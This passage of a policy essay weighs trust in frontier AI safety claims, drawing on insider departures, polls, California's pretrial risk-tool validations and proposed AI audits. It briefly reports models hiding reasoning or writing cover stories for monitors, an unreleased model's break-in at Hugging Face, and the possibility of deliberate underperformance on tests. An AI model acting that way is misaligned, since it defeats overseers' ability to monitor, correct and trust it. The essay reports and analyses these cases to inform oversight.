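They depend on insiders for that, and insiders take a risk when they talk. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes how three OpenAI alignment and safety researchers left just before Robinson's essay appeared. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, thought OpenAI needed to say what kind of information. He accepted that safety researchers can't freely reveal technical secrets, but wanted to know what could justify such drastic action.

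### Bengio's appeal to the staff

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who led the International AI Safety Report, asked safety-minded employees at frontier AI companies to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) concedes that staff have good reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that each company or country must win the race because its rivals would be worse.

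Two weeks earlier, Bengio had said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". By his account, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, gave the Council very similar speeches.

Bengio also writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Anthropic's August risk report called the risk from misaligned models "low, but still not negligible", so that risk fails Bengio's standard even if the report is entirely accurate.

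The drawback of his advice is that if the most careful people leave, less careful people will run the tests and write the system cards. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and says it needs time and "people like you". But his warnings began years before LawZero, so recruitment is unlikely to be his main motive.

### Doubts about unreleased models

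The broadest report of insiders' doubts came on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

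They worry partly about evidence. Developers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. According to these sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the monitors. If that is common, a clean monitoring report is much less informative.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. It said it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

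The two companies' hesitation to release their models could be good news, since a safety framework is supposed to stop dangerous models from reaching the public. But Anthropic concedes in its reply that holding a model back isn't enough, and Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Some employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety in the end.

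It is hard to say how typical these people are. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it, and reporters hear more from worried employees than from contented ones. Nolan mentions a larger group of more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers who signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. But a person can want such tools and still believe every safety claim their company has made so far.

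Senior managers have come close to agreeing with the critics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who helps decide what the company builds, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### Promises that changed

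A company that has broken or rewritten an earlier safety promise gives people one reason to distrust its new safety claims. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the team Leike helped to lead. Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Later changes were mostly to the wording. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under it. OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only after publicly acknowledging the change and judging that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to persuasion that September, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation.

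Anthropic followed in 2026, when it loosened some of its commitments in February and redefined its higher biology threshold in May.

A careful AI company can sensibly argue that its promises should depend on what rivals do. If it stops while the others carry on, the world may be no safer, and the company loses its influence. But if every developer may relax its rules when a competitor does, the least careful company strongly influences everyone's standards. Such a promise is also very hard to break, so it is less useful to anyone trying to hold the company to it.

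The direction changed again after the summer's incidents. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. After Coxon's resignation, Amodei published a plan for developing AI more cautiously, and at the end of September the heads of the leading companies signed a safety pledge with President Trump. Сизов describes the pledge as non-binding and apparently rushed.

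These steps are hard to evaluate from outside. OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. That may be compatible with a pause in some of its other work, but people who heard about the pause could reasonably feel misled.

### Is the danger an advertisement?

Some critics distrust the companies for the opposite reason and think they exaggerate the danger. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia both overestimate what AI can do. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would suit it.

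Such critics can point to some of the companies' own actions. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than today's chatbots, because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The website 爱范儿 describes a standing joke about AI launches, that instead of calling something impressive, people now say it made them slump to the floor as if they had watched a nuclear explosion. The site asks for real evidence that AI has to slow down, beyond the companies' official risk reports.

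The strongest form of the charge, that the models aren't powerful enough to be dangerous, no longer holds up. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Nor does the evidence for the Hugging Face break-in depend on one company's word, since the victim was a different company.

A milder version is more plausible, in which the warnings are sincere but also happen to help the business. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported valuation of up to $2 trillion, and OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Talk of extinction had evidently not scared investors away. Both companies also had a routine legal reason to sound alarmed, because American law requires a company to disclose serious risks before it sells shares.

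Still, some of the warnings are poor advertising. A company trying to impress customers would be unlikely to have its alignment lead announce that it had no plan for its most important problem. Delaying a model's training also costs money, although Anthropic is the only source for how much it delayed.

People who resign face a similar accusation. According to 爱范儿, some commenters wanted anyone who left an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and how many they had sold. That would be useful to know, but it might not discredit the people who resigned. A former employee who still owns shares loses money if people believe the warning, which makes it more credible. One who has already sold can afford to speak, but having sold doesn't give them a reason to lie.

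AI companies' warnings have not earned them trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders. At least 47% must therefore share the executives' stated fear but have little or no trust in them. Their distrust is understandable, since the executives keep building the technology they warn about.

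### A reversal, or distrust from the start?

Organisations such as the Pretrial Justice Institute promoted risk scores and then publicly withdrew their support. There is no record of a similar reversal in American public opinion of AI. People were wary before developers made formal safety claims, became warier in the first half of 2023, and have changed little since. Their attitude is better described as distrust from the start than as a collapse of trust, although Edelman's figures suggest that trust in AI companies was somewhat higher in 2019.

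Experts were also worried before the recent headlines. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of it. Bengio did change his mind. He writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he didn't want to believe that his life's work could do harm, and that he couldn't keep doing so after ChatGPT. But he changed his mind about AI itself, and he did so before most of the safety claims were made.

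The closest parallel to the Pretrial Justice Institute is a few insiders. Robinson helped write OpenAI's rules and spent years producing the reports based on them, then decided that this was not enough. Coxon moved from OpenAI to the company best known for taking safety seriously and later condemned both. Their departures look like real changes of mind, and they should count for more than a poll because these people knew the work. Nobody has measured how many of their colleagues have also changed their minds, or how many never believed the safety claims.

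Informed outsiders still judge AI safety claims one at a time. Mowshowitz, for example, accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5.2 and rejected another.

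## Can independent checks keep or restore trust?

Mowshowitz could judge Anthropic's conclusions only on evidence that Anthropic had chosen to publish. An outside auditor could also examine the unpublished evidence. Courts have tried something similar for years by having researchers test risk scores on local cases and publish the results. Such checks can improve a tool and persuade people who distrust it. In California they revealed flaws, but there is little sign that they persuaded anyone.

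### What California requires

California passed Senate Bill (SB) 36 in 2019, a year after SB 10, which voters later rejected. Courthouse News describes SB 36 as a compromise, made because civil rights advocates strongly disliked risk assessment.

SB 36 applies to local agencies that score people for the courts before trial. Each agency must validate its tool at least every three years by testing how accurately it predicts missed hearings and new offences, and whether it is biased by gender, race or ethnicity. The agency should use its own recent cases if it can. It must publish the study, along with every item on the scoresheet and its weight. It must also choose a tool that allows this, which rules out COMPAS while its formula stays secret.

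California's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, must publish a yearly report with figures such as the tool's accuracy by race and how often judges depart from its recommendation. According to California Courts, these reports cover state-funded programmes, including a pilot that 17 courts joined (Judicial Council of California, 2024).

SB 36 sets no minimum accuracy and no penalty for bias. An agency complies if it tests its tool and publishes the results, even if they show that the tool treats groups differently.

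### What Los Angeles found

County of Los Angeles' *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) tested the PSA on people released before trial between March and December 2020.

| Outcome before trial | Share of cases | How well the PSA ranked people |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 7.1% | Good |
| New arrest | 37.2% | Excellent |
| New arrest leading to charges | 15.6% | Excellent |
| New arrest leading to conviction | 11.3% | Good |
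| New violent arrest | 8.6% | Fair |

These ratings sound better than they are. On the scale used, a tool is "good" if it ranks a random pair of cases correctly 64% of the time and "excellent" at 71%, while guessing would get 50%. Also, more than half of the new arrests led to no recorded charges, though the courts' reports to the state were incomplete.

The study did find racial differences among defendants with the same score. In the middle of the scale for missed hearings, white defendants missed court less often than Black or Hispanic defendants. At the middle and higher scores for new crime, police arrested Black defendants less often than white or Hispanic defendants, so a high score overstated the risk for Black defendants relative to the others. DeMichele and colleagues found differences in the same direction in Kentucky, so chance or local conditions probably don't fully explain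 them.

However, the sample was unusual. Many people went home without an assessment during the pandemic, and the study could include only cases that had already ended, which favoured quick ones.

Los Angeles called for more research into the differences and into whether new weights would help. The statewide response, the Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023), came out six months after the deadline in SB 36. It made four general recommendations and reasonably left each county to work out its own strategy, because no two had the same problems, but this meant that nobody was required to fix anything.

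Some agencies did keep checking. Sonoma County (2023) published a second validation of its PSA, using data up to January 2022.

### How good the checks were

The studies were independent of the PSA's maker but not of the courts. The Judicial Council ran the pilot programme and also provided validation studies of the tools in it.

A check also depends on the records available. NAPSA's 2020 standards call for local validation, and New Mexico's courts commissioned a validation study from Severson and colleagues. The researchers began with 53,268 potential cases, but poor jail records forced them to base their main results on 10,872 cases from two of the six districts they had meant to study. Despite the poor jail records and missing race data, they recommended that the courts keep using the PSA while improving their records.

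Local studies can find faults that a national one would miss. In Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, a 2024 study found that the PSA's age factors were almost unrelated to new crime. A court that knows this can ask for different weights. Minnesota and Allegheny County revised their tools after similar studies, so validation can improve a tool when officials act on the results.

### Did the critics change their minds?

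Human Rights Watch objected to risk assessment tools both before and after SB 36. In December 2018 it opposed SB 10, partly because of its reliance on "profile-based risk assessment tools" (Human Rights Watch, 2018). After SB 36 passed, its researcher John Raphling told Courthouse News that the tools were "inescapably biased based on race, class and age". He also disliked their "thin veneer of scientific accuracy", and thought a defendant could at least challenge a judge.

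Raphling spoke before the 2020 referendum, and so before Los Angeles published its results. His comments therefore show only that the promise of testing didn't persuade him. But it is hard to see how even a perfect result could have persuaded him. He objected that police stop, search and arrest Black and Latino people more often, and a validation study compares the scores with those same arrests.

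A check is unlikely to reassure people if it leaves out the harm they fear. Disability Rights California (2019) withdrew its support for SB 36 after legislators removed disability from the list of biases that a study had to cover.

This may be why publishing the PSA's weights did not protect it either. Openness and testing can show whether a tool works as its makers describe, but many critics had already accepted that the PSA did and still thought courts should not use it.

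### What an AI audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to examine the whole of an AI company. An auditor can't simply compare an AI developer's claims with court records. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, now leads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

Under the proposal, private firms and non-profits would audit AI developers, while governments would set minimum rules and supervise the auditors, much as they do in financial auditing. An auditor would check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards.

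The proposed audits would cover the whole company because an auditor can be right about one product and miss a bigger danger elsewhere. For example, an auditor who tested only the public version of Claude would not have noticed that Anthropic's biology filter was off for its contractors.

The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions. Its cost estimates are very rough.

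| Level | Time and access | Cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; testing of several model versions, some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; test logs, safety records, partial access to a model's internals, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
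| 3 | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 audits for every frontier developer and, soon, Level 2 audits for the most advanced ones. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first Level 1 audits. In January 2026, they thought Level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

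Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold. A Level 1 auditor checking that judgement could run some tests but would largely have to take the company's word for the rest. A Level 2 auditor could repeat a sample of Anthropic's tests, look for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and read the records of how staff reached the decision. That would be a real improvement on the system card. But no auditor could observe how the model performs in an actual weapons programme, or determine by measurement how much help is too much.

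AI audits also go out of date quickly. California allows three years between validations, which is tolerable for a scoresheet that hardly changes, but Anthropic released four models between June and November 2026. The paper therefore recommends that every audit list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and lapse when those conditions change.

### Who has to have one

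The European Union comes closest to requiring outside assessment. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must get independent evaluations of their models, including after release, if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. At the start of 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

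The exception for companies that can't find an assessor could matter a lot. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on assessing frontier AI from outside.

American state laws require less. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar.

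At the federal level, independent checks are only promised. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed a pledge with President Trump titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to work with an "independent external auditor" and have a committee of its board review the findings. According to the pledge, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

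The pledge had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. There is no stated deadline for the audits to finish. The order of the deadlines is also odd. The companies will write their own minimum standards for safety controls but don't need to have them until 31 January, so the auditors will start work before they have to be given any standards to audit against.

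### What the public wants

Most Americans favour something stricter than a voluntary plan. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the poll of 1,202 adults ended two days before the White House announced its voluntary plan, so respondents weren't reacting to it.

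It is unusual for 86% of Americans to agree on anything, and the question included a downside. But it didn't specify who would set the standards, and 69% of the same people thought it important to stay ahead of China. Some of the 86% might reconsider if a standard visibly let China catch up.

People can want an independent check without believing its result. Since 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders, at least 60% must both distrust them and want independent standards. Some of these people might believe a company that met the standards, while others may want standards mainly because they expect companies to fail them.

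Yoshua Bengio supports audits, but one that confirmed a developer's low estimate of catastrophic risk would not satisfy him, because he accepts no level of that risk. He co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing*, though being a co-author did not mean endorsing everything in it.

### Objections to AI audits

An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues take this problem seriously, citing the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. They would forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient in order to be hired again the next year. Financial auditors often have to worry about their independence once a single client provides 10% or 15% of their fees, and an AI auditor could easily exceed that share because there are so few frontier developers.

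Insurers, regulators or a levy on the industry could pay instead. The authors don't know which would work best, and they wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies to hire their own auditors.

The Arnold Foundation's Kentucky study showed that money from an interested party doesn't always decide the result. But the researchers also published counts that readers could use for their own calculations. Much of the evidence in an AI audit would stay confidential, so readers would rely far more on the auditor's character.

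Auditors may also see too little. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access rarely had more than a few weeks, and companies sometimes changed a model in the middle of a test. Other industries share secrets safely, as when companies planning a merger let a separate team read confidential files in a controlled setting. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the tests, though only on small systems. Even limited access can help, since British and American government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release.

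The lack of an agreed standard is a harder problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI, and that the science changes too fast for a stable consensus. An auditor can still hold a company to its own policy. But Anthropic reworded its higher biology threshold a few weeks before a close decision, and an auditor who checked only whether staff had applied the new wording correctly would have missed the more important question of whether the change was justified. Even an agreed standard would not end the argument. Researchers have long agreed on how to measure a risk score's accuracy but still disagree about whether 65% is good.

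Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and calls this a giant loophole in the White House deal. Her firm sells AI assessments under an accreditation scheme, so stricter rules on who may do them could bring it business. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom also work for organisations that assess AI, want an official body that could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation. The United States created such a body for financial auditors after Enron. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that President Trump described a looser arrangement for AI companies, in which "they're going to be policing each other."

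Finally, a company could use an audit as publicity. Northpointe presented the Loomis ruling as approval of COMPAS, although the court had sharply limited how judges could use the tool. An AI developer could likewise advertise a three-week test of one product as proof that the company is safe. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its assurance level, its scope and anything the company refused to show, and that an unjustified refusal count against the company.

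That would help careful readers, but most people will hear only that the company passed. Financial auditors have had this problem for decades, because the public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Such a misunderstanding can do a lot of harm when something goes wrong. After the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, distrust spread to other companies and lasted for years. If an AI developer passed a Level 1 audit and then caused a disaster, people would have little reason to believe its competitors' audits, even if those were much more thorough.
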